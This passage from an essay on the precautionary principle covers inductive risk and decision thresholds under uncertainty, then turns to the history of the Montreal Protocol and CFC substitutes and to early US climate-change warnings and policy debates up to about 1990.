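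Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* that even the simplest model of global warming did not meet the known conditions under which expecting to learn more justifies stronger early cuts in emissions. Gollier and colleagues describe that work as showing that irreversibility could in some situations even justify higher emissions now.

Other economists think these exceptions matter less than they seem to. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argued in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the condition found by Gollier and colleagues is sufficient but not necessary, so early caution can still be right when the condition fails. They examined two cases in which the usual argument for flexibility does fail, and judged them somewhat special and probably unimportant in practice. They may well be right, but this doesn't justify a general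 rule in favour of early action. A government still has to judge whether the harm or the measure would be harder to undo in each case.

None of these models supports the remedy requirement. In them, society is waiting to learn more about the damage, and it can cut its consumption at any time. If learning favours less early action, that is because society will be able to act more precisely later, which is possible only if a later response would still work.

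### How much evidence is enough?

The 5 percent break-even probability in the first example is in effect a standard of evidence, and it depends entirely on the costs and effects of the restriction. Philosophers discuss this point as inductive risk, the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic argument that how strong the evidence for a hypothesis needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. A firm should be very sure before it accepts that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but it can accept on much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

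In the example, a government that restricts a harmless activity wastes 20. One that fails to restrict a real hazard loses 380, which is the 400 it could have saved minus the 20 the restriction would have cost. A missed hazard is therefore 19 times as costly as a false alarm, and the break-even probability is 5 percent (20 divided by 400). A government that insisted on being 95 percent sure would be acting as if a false alarm were 19 times as costly as a missed hazard.

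The probability of harm needed to justify action also depends on the measure. A ban that cost 300 and prevented 90 percent of the loss would need a probability of one in three, while the research needed about one in a hundred. So a legislator can't judge whether scientists have enough evidence of a risk without considering a specific measure. Requiring evidence is still separate from requiring a remedy, but it is reasonable to ask for less evidence when a measure is cheap and effective.

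Many scientists would reply that they should only report the probability and let politicians decide whether it is high enough. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. This answer is rather thin. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics were right to attack his argument, but she defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

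Douglas (2000) gives a better answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She argues that scientists make many uncertain choices before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave rats dioxin for two years and then counted liver tumours on microscope slides. Pathologists reclassified the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the paper industry's request, and got different counts each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review could not agree on all the slides, so they decided by majority vote. According to Douglas, their review led Maine to relax its rules.

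A pathologist who counts every doubtful slide as cancer will make dioxin look more dangerous, which may cause needless regulation, while one who counts none will make it look safer, which may expose the public to harm. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help prevent bias, but in this study the higher doses had visibly damaged the liver, so experts could recognise the high-dose slides. A minister who receives only a single estimate of the risk cannot see how these decisions affected it.

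Study size raises the same issue. The Dow study had 50 female rats at each dose. If a dose gives cancer to one extra rat in 100, it will cause an average of half an extra case in a group of 50, which no statistical test could detect. Larger studies would make both kinds of error less likely, but Douglas puts the price of a two-year study with 200 rats at roughly $3 million. When scientists report no significant effect, a government should therefore ask how large an effect would have to be for their study to detect it.

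Philosophers such as Ernan McMullin have objected that weighing the consequences of error is a job for those who apply the science. Douglas replies that those who apply it cannot weigh choices they never see, and that people treat what scientists say as authoritative. It seems, then, that scientists should at least tell governments which way they leaned in doubtful cases.

### What Principle 15 asks for

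The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation" where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Gollier and colleagues quote the last phrase with "and" instead of "or", which would exclude serious damage that people could later repair.

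The precautionary principle rules out only the demand for full certainty and does not specify how much certainty is enough. Read with the argument about inductive risk, it means that governments should not set the standard of evidence at its maximum, a standard hardly anyone would openly defend.

Principle 15 is about "postponing" measures, so it has no guidance for a government that knows of no useful measure. But the measure does not have to be a remedy. The restriction in the example leaves 60 percent of the loss in place, and it would still be covered if it was worth its price. Research fits the text less well, because a study does not itself prevent any degradation. Still, it would be odd to conclude that research is optional, since it is the better purchase at both probabilities in the table.

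The term "cost-effective" is also imprecise. It often means the cheapest way to reach a given goal, but Principle 15 does not set a goal. If it means that the benefits should exceed the costs, applying it requires some idea of how likely the harm is, and the principle was created because that is uncertain. A French law of 1995, quoted by Gollier and colleagues, calls for measures "at an acceptable cost", so someone still has to judge what cost is acceptable.

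### Can precaution forbid everything?

Stronger versions of the principle say that if an activity might cause serious harm, governments should stop it until someone shows that it is safe. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the best-known objection to them, notably in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Nuclear power might cause a disaster, for example, but giving it up might mean burning more coal, which also kills people. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves them exposed to the disease it treats. Sunstein thought the principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice some of these risks and overlook the others. He did not object to weak versions such as Principle 15.

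In the numerical example, at a probability of 10 percent, the restriction alone lowers the expected cost from 100 to 80. But if it also drives people to a substitute with its own chance of causing a loss of 1,000, the restriction does more harm than good once that chance is above just 2 percent. A rule against anything that might be dangerous would forbid both the original product and the substitute, so it is no help when people need one or the other.

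One reply to Sunstein is that the precautionary principle should apply only where there is some scientific evidence of danger. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that a government should use the same standard of evidence for the dangers of a precaution as for the dangers it is meant to prevent. Suppose good animal studies suggest that a pesticide is harmful, while the case against its replacement is only speculation. A government that requires animal studies will restrict the pesticide and permit the replacement. This answers Sunstein in many cases, but not when the evidence against both is about equally good. The government can then do little except compare the risks.

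Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, defends a narrower principle. He would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when nobody has reliable probabilities, some options could end in an unacceptable outcome, and people care relatively little about what they would give up by playing safe. Sunstein has also supported a special rule for catastrophes, so their views are closer than they may appear.

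The conditions are essential because a simple worst-case rule leads to strange decisions. In the original example, the restriction alone costs 620 at worst. If the government also pays for research, the worst case rises to 625, because the research may fail. A government following the rule would therefore cancel the research to save 5, even though the research has an even chance of preventing most of the remaining loss.

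All these replies defend the precautionary principle by making it look more like an ordinary weighing of risks. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, warn that politicians can also misuse the principle for demagogy or protectionism, for instance to keep out foreign goods. Some warnings have also turned out to be false alarms, so treating every warning as a reason to restrict something does real harm.

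### When nobody agrees on the probability

The reasoning so far relies on a probability, but in the hardest cases, such as advanced AI, experts disagree widely about what it is. For some hazards, nobody has a well-founded figure. The OECD chapter calls this "pure uncertainty" and suggests that waiting can still help if it reveals the probabilities, but the harm may come first.

A disagreement matters less than it seems if all the estimates lead to the same choice. In the first example, doing nothing is best below about 1.1 percent, research alone is best from there to about 9.1 percent, and research and the restriction together are best above that. The decision is therefore the same whether the risk is 2 percent or 8 percent, and it is also the same at 15 percent and 60 percent. Being wrong about which side of a threshold the true figure is on also matters little if the figure is close to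 the threshold. At 10 percent, leaving out the restriction makes the expected outcome worse by only 2.

Asking advisers whether the probability is above some threshold is therefore often more useful than asking them for a figure. But this works badly when the possible loss is enormous. If the loss were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the restriction alone would break even at 0.005 percent, and nobody can tell 0.005 percent from 0.001 percent for an event that has never happened. Critics of precaution have reason to be suspicious when people multiply a tiny, invented probability by a vast loss to justify almost anything, but treating a small, uncertain probability as zero is just as arbitrary.

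Averaging the experts' estimates is not neutral either, because the result depends on who is in the group. A government can instead ask how much it would regret each choice if one side or the other proved right. Suppose that sceptics put the probability at 0.1 percent and the scientists giving the warning put it at 50 percent. If the government adopts both measures and the sceptics are right, it will spend about 24 more than it needed to. If it pays only for research and the scientists are right, its expected cost will be 90 higher than it could have been. A government that wants to limit the larger regret should therefore adopt both measures.

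This method also depends on whose estimates the government takes seriously, and anyone can widen the range by naming a more extreme figure. The price of the restriction matters a lot too. If the restriction cost 100, the regret from adopting it would be about 104 if the sceptics were right, while the regret from leaving it out would be only 10 if the scientists were right. The government would then do better to pay for research alone and spend some of the money looking for a cheaper restriction.

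## Did the ozone treaty wait for substitutes for CFCs?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Researchers at General Motors developed them in the 1920s, and manufacturers first used them in refrigerators to replace toxic or flammable refrigerants. Because CFCs were cheap and stable, they were later used in spray cans, air conditioners, insulating foam and cleaning fluids for electronic circuits. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that began to phase them out, is the best-documented test of whether governments act on a warning before they have a remedy. People still disagree about whether the substitutes or the treaty came first.

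The warning came in 1974 from Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California at Irvine. The British scientist James Lovelock had found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Molina and Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each atom can then destroy ozone in two steps:

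Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can repeat the cycle, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The two chemists also estimated that CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, so the damage would continue long after production stopped. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

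### Spray cans

In the mid-1970s, more than half of the CFCs used in the United States went into aerosol sprays, according to *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993), an Environmental Protection Agency rule that also gives the history of the policy. Sprays were the easiest use to replace. Deodorant, for example, can be sprayed with another propellant gas or a hand pump, or applied with a roll-on.

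In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported the theory that CFCs deplete ozone but advised the government to postpone regulation, according to the timeline in NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. DuPont, which had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, also asked for a delay of two or three years. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's history of DuPont's strategy, *There's Money in the Air* (1997), the company promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

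Consumers and spray makers began moving away from CFCs before any federal ban took effect. Johnson Wax, a large manufacturer, gave up CFC propellants in 1975, and others followed. By 1977 American aerosols released about 300 million pounds of CFCs a year, down from 511 million in 1973, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978). That is a fall of about 41 percent.

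In March 1978 three federal agencies banned CFC propellants in all but essential sprays. Chemical companies had to stop making CFCs for most sprays in October, spray makers had to stop using them in December, and shipments between states had to end the following April. Exempt sprays included some inhaled medicines and aircraft maintenance products. The Consumer Product Safety Commission expected the ban to affect a third to a half of the 2.4 billion spray cans sold each year. Most of the others already used different propellants.

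The American Chemical Society objected when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed its part of the ban. The FDA's final rule, included in the Reagan Library's folder of official papers *Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)* (2024), quotes the society as saying that no agency had previously regulated on an "unverified scientific projection". The society called this "a very dangerous precedent" and thought waiting a year or two would make very little difference to the ozone layer. The FDA replied that scientists had tested several parts of the theory and that the law did not require it to wait for actual injury. It added that alternatives existed, that any inconvenience was small compared with the risk, and that it would suspend or withdraw the rule if further research justified this.

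The society complained about the evidence, but DuPont complained about the remedy. A spokesman said that the timetable "leaves us without a short-term replacement for aerosol products". DuPont wanted a new chemical to sell. A deodorant maker only needed some way to get deodorant out of a can, so it could have a remedy before DuPont did.

The ban cut the use of CFCs in American sprays by about 95 percent and the country's total consumption by nearly half. But EPA notes that use in refrigeration, foam and solvents then grew so much that by 1985 the total was above its level before 1974. Ending most use in sprays had delayed the problem by several years, but CFCs were harder to replace in the remaining uses.

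### A search that stopped

Companies began looking for other substitutes after the 1974 warning. According to *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (Seidel, Ye and Andersen, 2015), the industry responded to the warning by developing and patenting processes for making hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several replacements for CFCs, but all were too toxic or too expensive.

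In 1980 the EPA proposed to regulate CFCs in products other than sprays, after a National Academy report predicted that CFCs would destroy 16 percent of the ozone. Producers and users set up a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the plan. The plan stalled. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, disliked new regulation, and Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 lowered the expected loss to between 2 and 4 percent.

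The search for substitutes largely stopped as well. Relying on the historian Edward Parson, Dugoua (2023) says in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and ended their research programmes around 1981. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Refrigerator makers had no reason to pay more for a gas that cooled no better, so DuPont had no reason to build a factory to make one.

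The warning led companies to search for substitutes, but they stopped searching once they no longer expected regulation. By the early 1980s there was no commercial substitute, partly because no rule pushed companies to develop one. Waiting for a substitute before regulating would therefore have delayed both.

### From Vienna to Montreal

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The case against CFCs still rested on theory and models, and few uses other than sprays had a tested replacement at a price customers would pay. In keeping with this state of knowledge, the convention set no limit on CFCs. President Reagan's message to the Senate, in the same folder at the Reagan Library, describes an agreement to cooperate in research and exchange information, which could later serve as a framework for common regulations.

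About two months later, British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. No model had predicted a loss so large or so fast, and scientists spent the next two years arguing over whether industrial chlorine or a natural process was responsible. The "ozone hole" showed that something was badly wrong but did not prove that CFCs had caused it. Maxwell and Briscoe observe that its political effect was much greater than its scientific effect. In John Kingdon's terms, it opened a policy window.

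The replacements chemists had in mind were close relatives of CFCs. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms in each molecule. Replacing one of them with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC), which does much less damage to ozone, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which does none. Chemists had known of such molecules for decades, at least on paper, but that did not mean the molecules were ready for use in a car's air conditioner.

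Seidel and colleagues describe what was available when the negotiators met. HCFC-22 was already on the market and could replace CFCs in some uses. HCFC-141b for foam, HCFC-123 for the cooling systems of large buildings and HCFC-225 for solvents were promising, but companies had not finished testing them or begun producing them commercially. HFC-134a, the leading candidate to replace CFC-12, existed only in laboratory quantities. It had passed short-term toxicity tests, but the long-term tests had not begun.

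Governments could also cut CFC use without any new chemical. Countries that still used CFCs in sprays could copy the American ban. Factories could recover and recycle CFCs or waste less, though few did so at the time. According to Dugoua, the first large cuts would cost little, but further cuts would become steeply more expensive, and nobody could say what the last ones would cost.

The Montreal Protocol, which the United States and 22 other countries signed in September 1987, roughly followed that curve. It froze industrial countries' production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989 and required them to halve both by 1998. It also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that did not join, so companies could not escape the limits just by moving there. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), a summary of expert reviews, states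 that the protocol's scientific basis was a theoretical prediction of what would happen if CFCs kept accumulating.

Within weeks after the treaty was signed, data from research flights over Antarctica linked chlorine compounds to the ozone hole. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed the link and reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within a week of that report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

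### The case that technology enabled the treaty

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, among others, has argued that the treaty largely served the interests of American manufacturers, who had already begun to move to safe alternatives. An economic theory supports this argument. Scott Barrett showed in 1994 that if countries are free to stay out of an environmental agreement, they will join in large numbers only when cutting pollution is cheap, in which case many would have made the cuts anyway. On this view, the protocol succeeded because a remedy already existed.

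Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had a commercial interest in an international agreement. The ban on sprays had left American producers with too much capacity, and for more than a decade the price of CFCs did not rise faster than inflation. Substitutes would be harder to make, so fewer companies could compete. DuPont was ahead of its rivals in research and expected to sell substitutes at five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced. But customers would not pay that price while they could still buy CFCs. Only governments could create a market for substitutes, and they would need an international agreement to stop European companies from selling CFCs while DuPont gave them up.

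In June 1986 two DuPont scientists reviewed the evidence and found that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every assumption they tried. In September the company publicly supported international limits. The industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years, which greatly strengthened the case for a phase-out. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough.

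DuPont's managers gave a more flattering account, saying that the company simply followed the science. It did act within days of the 1988 report, but in 1987 it still held that the science justified a limit and not an immediate reduction, even as it backed a treaty that required one. Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont preferred the treaty to the stricter American law that might have come instead. Fear of regulation probably mattered as much as hope of profit, and the two are hard to separate because both depended on what governments would do.

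This history only partly supports the claim that technology enabled the treaty. DuPont had candidate substitutes and good reason to think they would work, which made it easier for the company to support a limit on CFCs. But it had stopped funding those same candidates when regulation seemed unlikely. Turning an identified molecule into a product takes much more work, and DuPont had no reason to finish that work until governments restricted CFCs.

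### The case that the treaty produced the technology

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, believed that the protocol had pushed industry in directions that seemed impossible two years earlier. He based this mainly on press reports. Eugenie Dugoua, an economist at the London School of Economics, looked for better evidence by counting patents and scientific articles. She published the final version of the study in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025.

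She listed 14 molecules that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. She then searched American patents and a large collection of scientific journals for every name chemists use for them, and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. Few of these dated from before 1987. Their number had not been rising much until then, but it rose sharply afterward.

Research on all sorts of chemicals might have grown in those years, so Dugoua needed a comparison group. She used hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. From a longer list she chose the 28 whose patent or article counts had followed the most similar trend before the treaty. The estimated effect is a difference between two differences:

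effect = (substitutes after − substitutes before) − (pollutants after − pollutants before)

Between 1988 and 1992, the average substitute had about 21 extra patents a year, an increase of almost 400 percent over the pre-treaty average of 5.4. For articles, which she followed until 1995, the increase was about 13 a year, or 576 percent over the earlier average of 2.2.

These figures are probably too high, because about 40 percent of the patents named more than one molecule and were counted once for each. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 substitutes as a single group, counting each document once. She compared the group with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of pollutants chosen to match the group's record up to 1985. Research on substitutes still more than doubled, but the increase was much smaller, at about 135 percent for patents and 180 percent for articles, or roughly 84 more patents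 and 49 more articles a year.

Dugoua found that patent filings rose only gradually after September 1987, which suggests that companies had not been keeping inventions secret until the treaty made them valuable. If they had, filings should have spiked within months as companies rushed to patent before their competitors. She also argues that such secrets were hard to keep, because a company had to test a new cleaning fluid or refrigerant with the customers who would use it. And 87 percent of the firms that patented in this field after 1987 had never done so before, though they accounted for only 43 percent of the patents.

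The objection is partly right. Within weeks of the treaty's signing, DuPont and Allied, the two most active companies, applied for several patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on some technologies. But most of their patents came from 1989 onwards, which fits companies resuming an old line of research better than companies releasing inventions they had held back.

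It is less certain that the treaty alone caused the increase. Proof that CFCs were destroying ozone arrived only months after the signing, and the comparison with air pollutants cannot separate the effect of that proof from the effect of the treaty. Consumer pressure was probably not the main cause, because Dugoua found that patents rose at a similar rate for substitutes used only in industry, which shoppers never see. Her estimates also include the effects of later amendments and of the national laws implementing the treaty. It seems safest to credit the increase to the whole body of binding rules that began in Montreal, and to the expectation that more would follow.

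Companies had known about the warning since 1974, and several countries had banned CFC sprays, but for more than a decade companies did little work on substitutes for the harder uses. That work grew quickly only when they expected CFCs to become scarce everywhere.

### Technology-forcing by stages

Technology-forcing regulation is risky because firms may fail to invent what the rule requires. The ozone treaty's negotiators reduced this risk by starting with a target that industry thought it could reach and planning from the start to revise it.

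Dugoua explains why this can work by changing one assumption in Barrett's theory. He treated the cost of cutting pollution as fixed, whereas she lets it fall as firms gain experience. Suppose that removing each unit of CFCs is worth 10 to the countries in an agreement, and that the easier half costs 3 a unit to remove and the harder half costs 15. Governments will agree to remove only the easier half. If that work lowers the cost of the harder half to 8, they will then agree to remove that too. A government that insisted on a complete phase-out at the start would get no agreement, and one that waited for the cost to fall first could wait for ever, because the cost falls only once the cuts have begun. Nothing guarantees that it will fall, and if it stayed at 15, the treaty would stop at half.

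Article 6 of the protocol required governments to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment. The first four panels covered the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics. More than 100 people from 22 countries wrote the technology review, with separate reports on refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and fire extinguishers. Governments could therefore consider each use separately, and a use in which CFCs were hard to replace did not have to delay action on the others. The table gives the main findings as UNEP summarised them in July 1989.

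| Use | What the technology panel thought feasible |
|---|---|
| Aerosol sprays | Enough alternatives to end the use of CFCs, except in some medical products and minor uses |
| Foams (25% of world use) | A cut of 60–70% by 1993 and almost complete replacement by 1995, largely dependent on new HCFCs |
| Cleaning solvents (16%) | Complete replacement by 2000, mostly possible without HCFCs |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning (25%) | New designs in many areas, but 15–20 years to replace all existing equipment |
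| Fire extinguishers containing halons, a related group of chemicals | No equivalent substitute; a cut of 50–60% by 1997 through more careful use |

The panel judged that countries could cut their overall use of the five CFCs by 95 to 98 percent by 2000. Negotiators had settled on a 50 percent cut less than two years earlier. But the panel's estimate assumed that the new HFCs and HCFCs would prove safe, and the final toxicity results were at least two years away. Several companies had already started building factories based on the early tests.

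In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to end production of these CFCs by 2000. They made this agreement before the final toxicity results were due on the panel's timetable. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they moved the CFC deadline up to 1996 and agreed to stop producing halons by 1994, with exceptions for essential uses of both.

EPA presents each tightening of the protocol as a response to worse news about the ozone layer, so the technical panels don't deserve all the credit. The science panel had warned in 1989 that atmospheric chlorine would at least double during the next century even if every country obeyed the original protocol. The 1991 assessment then found ozone losses in spring and summer as well as winter. It seems that the science gave governments a reason to go further, and the technical reviews made it harder to claim that doing so was impossible.

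Industry also moved faster than experts expected. In 1988 an international panel of chemical experts estimated that a new compound would take five to ten years to reach the market, and named the lack of global controls on CFCs as the greatest barrier. The finding about controls needs some caution because the EPA, which favoured them, had organised the panel, but it agrees with what DuPont had done in 1981. ICI and DuPont opened the first commercial HFC-134a factories in 1990. Early forecasts put the price of HFC-134a at three to eight times that of CFCs, but by 2015 it was a little over twice the old CFC price after inflation, according to Seidel and colleagues.

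Much of the remedy came from other products and processes rather than new chemicals. The 1989 panel expected these to meet about 60 percent of the demand for CFCs. Seidel and colleagues estimate that, together with recycling and lower emissions, they have replaced up to 85 percent of ozone-depleting substances. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning, or changed their manufacturing so that circuit boards needed no cleaning, rather than wait for DuPont to invent a new cleaning fluid. This cost DuPont the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. The state of HFC-134a in 1987 therefore gave little indication of how most CFCs would be replaced.

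### A partial remedy with the rest in sight

Whether governments acted before they had a remedy depends on the date and the use. When the United States banned CFC propellants in 1978, it already had a full remedy for most sprays, so the ban is weak evidence about whether governments need a remedy before they act. When the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, the signatories could make large cuts with existing methods, but for most of the remaining uses they had only promising substitutes that nobody had fully tested or produced on a commercial scale. When they agreed to a complete phase-out in 1990, those substitutes were much closer to ready, but some results were still missing.

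The strictest version of the remedy requirement, that a complete fix must exist first, would therefore have ruled out the Montreal Protocol. The milder version would have allowed it, because there was a good chance that CFCs could be cut by half. But the case does not show that governments will accept costly limits when they can see no remedy. CFCs were also unusually easy to limit, because a few large companies made most of them and they accounted for only a small part of the price of a refrigerator, whereas fossil fuels were used throughout the economy.

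The treaty might have passed even if the chemists had had no substitutes to offer. In Benedick's account, as Dugoua reports it, the outcome was uncertain until the last minute and depended on events that had little to do with research. Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled opponents within his own administration, and Britain, the main European opponent of controls, gave up the presidency of the European Community at a convenient time. Even so, the industry seems unlikely to have accepted limits so readily without a successor product in mind. The prospect of substitutes probably made the treaty easier to reach, but a government that insisted on finished ones would have been waiting for factories that companies had no reason to build.

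## What happened to climate warnings issued before clean energy was cheap?

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat near the Earth's surface. American scientists warned their president about this in 1965, when fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy and no substitute was nearly as cheap. The climate is a harder test of the remedy requirement than the ozone layer because for decades the remedy was missing, expensive or unpopular.

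### Reflecting sunlight instead of burning less fuel

In 1965, a panel under the oceanographer Roger Revelle issued a warning about carbon dioxide in an appendix to the President's Science Advisory Committee's report *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*. The panel expected carbon dioxide in the air to rise by close to 25 percent by 2000. Using another scientist's calculations, it estimated a warming of between 0.6 and 4°C, but thought those calculations probably exaggerated the effect. It hoped that computer models would allow useful predictions within two or three years.

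The only countermeasures in the panel's conclusions were ways of changing the climate back. One was to spread small reflective particles on the sea, at perhaps $100 per square mile. Making the Earth 1 percent more reflective would cost about $500 million a year, and the panel wrote that "costs of this magnitude do not seem excessive". It also wanted research on seeding high clouds. It did not propose burning less fuel, and it did not discuss in its conclusions how the particles would affect marine life. The committee did suggest special taxes on polluters, according to Climate Files' *1965 President’s Science Advisory Committee Report on Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*, but to discourage pollution in general.

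In 1965 the panel asked only for measurements, better models and research on countermeasures, so nobody had to defend inaction. But according to *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act of 1970*, scientists recognised by the late 1960s that dealing with warming could affect energy production and the car industry. They knew a remedy might be expensive well before they knew how much warming to expect.

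### Three degrees, and a plan for more coal

In the National Academies' *Energy and Climate* (1977), another panel under Revelle considered which human actions, if any, could reduce the climatic changes or soften their effects. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) reports that the panel thought the threat of more than 6°C of warming would curb the growth of fossil fuel use long before that much warming happened. The panel's specific recommendations were for research.

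Two years later the White House asked for an independent check of the science. In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), Charney, Arakawa and colleagues estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf (2015) calls the 3°C estimate "well confirmed today".

Charney and his colleagues left out the social consequences and proposed no remedy, but they did estimate how the date when carbon dioxide would double depended on fuel use. If fuel use grew by 4 percent a year, the doubling would come by about 2030. Growth of 2 percent would delay it by 15 to 20 years, and constant use would delay it until well into the twenty-second century. Holding fuel use constant would have been a painful interim measure for a growing world economy, but it would have left most of a century to look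 for something better.

The 1979 report *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* said that the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades, so people might notice nothing until a good deal of climate change was inevitable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that oversaw the study, wrote in the foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". If he was right, a government that waited for visible proof would use up the time it needed to develop a remedy.

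Meanwhile the government was planning to burn more coal. An oil embargo had frightened the country, and in July 1979 President Carter proposed an $88 billion plan to make liquid fuel from coal and shale. Gordon MacDonald, a geophysicist, argued in the *Washington Post* that subsidising these synthetic fuels would be a mistake, because they produced more carbon dioxide than the existing mix of fuels. MacDonald was also the lead author of a study in which JASON, a group of scientists who advised on defence, concluded that it was "not the proper moment to undertake far-reaching actions" against carbon dioxide. These positions were consistent, because the country could refuse to subsidise a dirtier fuel without first having a substitute for all its fossil fuels, though it would have needed some other answer to the oil shortage.

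In April 1980, a draft report on carbon dioxide from another White House office angered Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser. He called the hazards "so speculative and uncertain" that raising widespread concern was a disservice to the public, especially during a "great national trauma" over energy, inflation and foreign affairs. He objected mainly to the evidence, but the energy crisis also made any remedy look more expensive.

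In June 1980 Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, with a goal of producing two million barrels a day by 1992. The fuel cost more than ordinary oil, and Congress closed the corporation in the mid-1980s after oil prices fell. So politicians were willing to back an expensive, immature energy technology on a huge scale when the danger was an oil shortage.

### Waiting for the fog to lift

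The law that created the corporation also ordered a study of carbon dioxide. The Carbon Dioxide Assessment Committee, led by the physicist William Nierenberg, produced *Changing climate* (1983), which compared the risks with the costs of reducing them. The committee advised more research and no immediate change in American energy policy. It wrote in the preface that carbon dioxide was among the problems that have no "solution" in the sense of "an agreed course of action", but that such problems can be too important to ignore "until the fog lifts".

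The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the chapter on what warming would mean for society. He gave a large role to adaptation, such as changing crops, building sea defences or moving. The chapter largely repeated the conclusions of a 1980 letter from Schelling and several colleagues, who had written, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop." This argument from option value depends on how quickly a country can change its energy supply once it has learned enough. That change can be slow, because a coal power station can run for 40 years or more.

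Historians disagree about how the committee reached its advice. Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued in 2008 that Nierenberg, the chairman, had played down the physical scientists' concerns and relied on the economists. His son, Nicolas Nierenberg, and colleagues reject this, and attribute the advice to "the uncertainties, and to a lack of good alternatives". Despite the family tie, they make a good case that the advice was ordinary for its time. An international meeting at Villach in Austria, for example, had also called it premature to plan controls on carbon dioxide. If they are right, the committee was cautious both because the evidence was uncertain and because it saw no good remedy.

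The Environmental Protection Agency was more worried about the warming and even more pessimistic about the remedies. In *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?*, also published in 1983, its analysts expected 2°C of warming by about 2040. They calculated that a worldwide tax of up to 300 percent on fossil fuels would delay this by only about five years, and a ban on coal by 2000 by about 15. The main obstacle here was the lack of a good remedy rather than doubt about the risk. But a 15-year delay still has some value if researchers use the time well.

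### From Hansen's testimony to a treaty

In June 1988 James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a Senate committee that he was 99 percent confident the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. "The greenhouse effect has been detected," he said, "and it is changing our climate now." He presented evidence but left it to others to propose a remedy. Days later, scientists and officials at a conference in Toronto called for an initial cut in carbon dioxide emissions, to about 20 percent below 1988 levels by 2005.

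Opponents attacked both the evidence and the remedy. In a 1989 report for the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank, the physicists William Nierenberg, Robert Jastrow and Frederick Seitz argued that the sun could explain much of the warming. Seitz had served on the committee that issued the 1965 report. The White House budget office also inserted doubts into Hansen's 1989 testimony.

The economists Alan Manne and Richard Richels estimated in 1990 that cutting emissions by 20 percent would cost the United States between $0.8 trillion and $3.6 trillion over the following century, depending largely on which technologies became available. Anyone who cited the higher figure to oppose a cut was therefore partly assuming that the search for a remedy would go badly.

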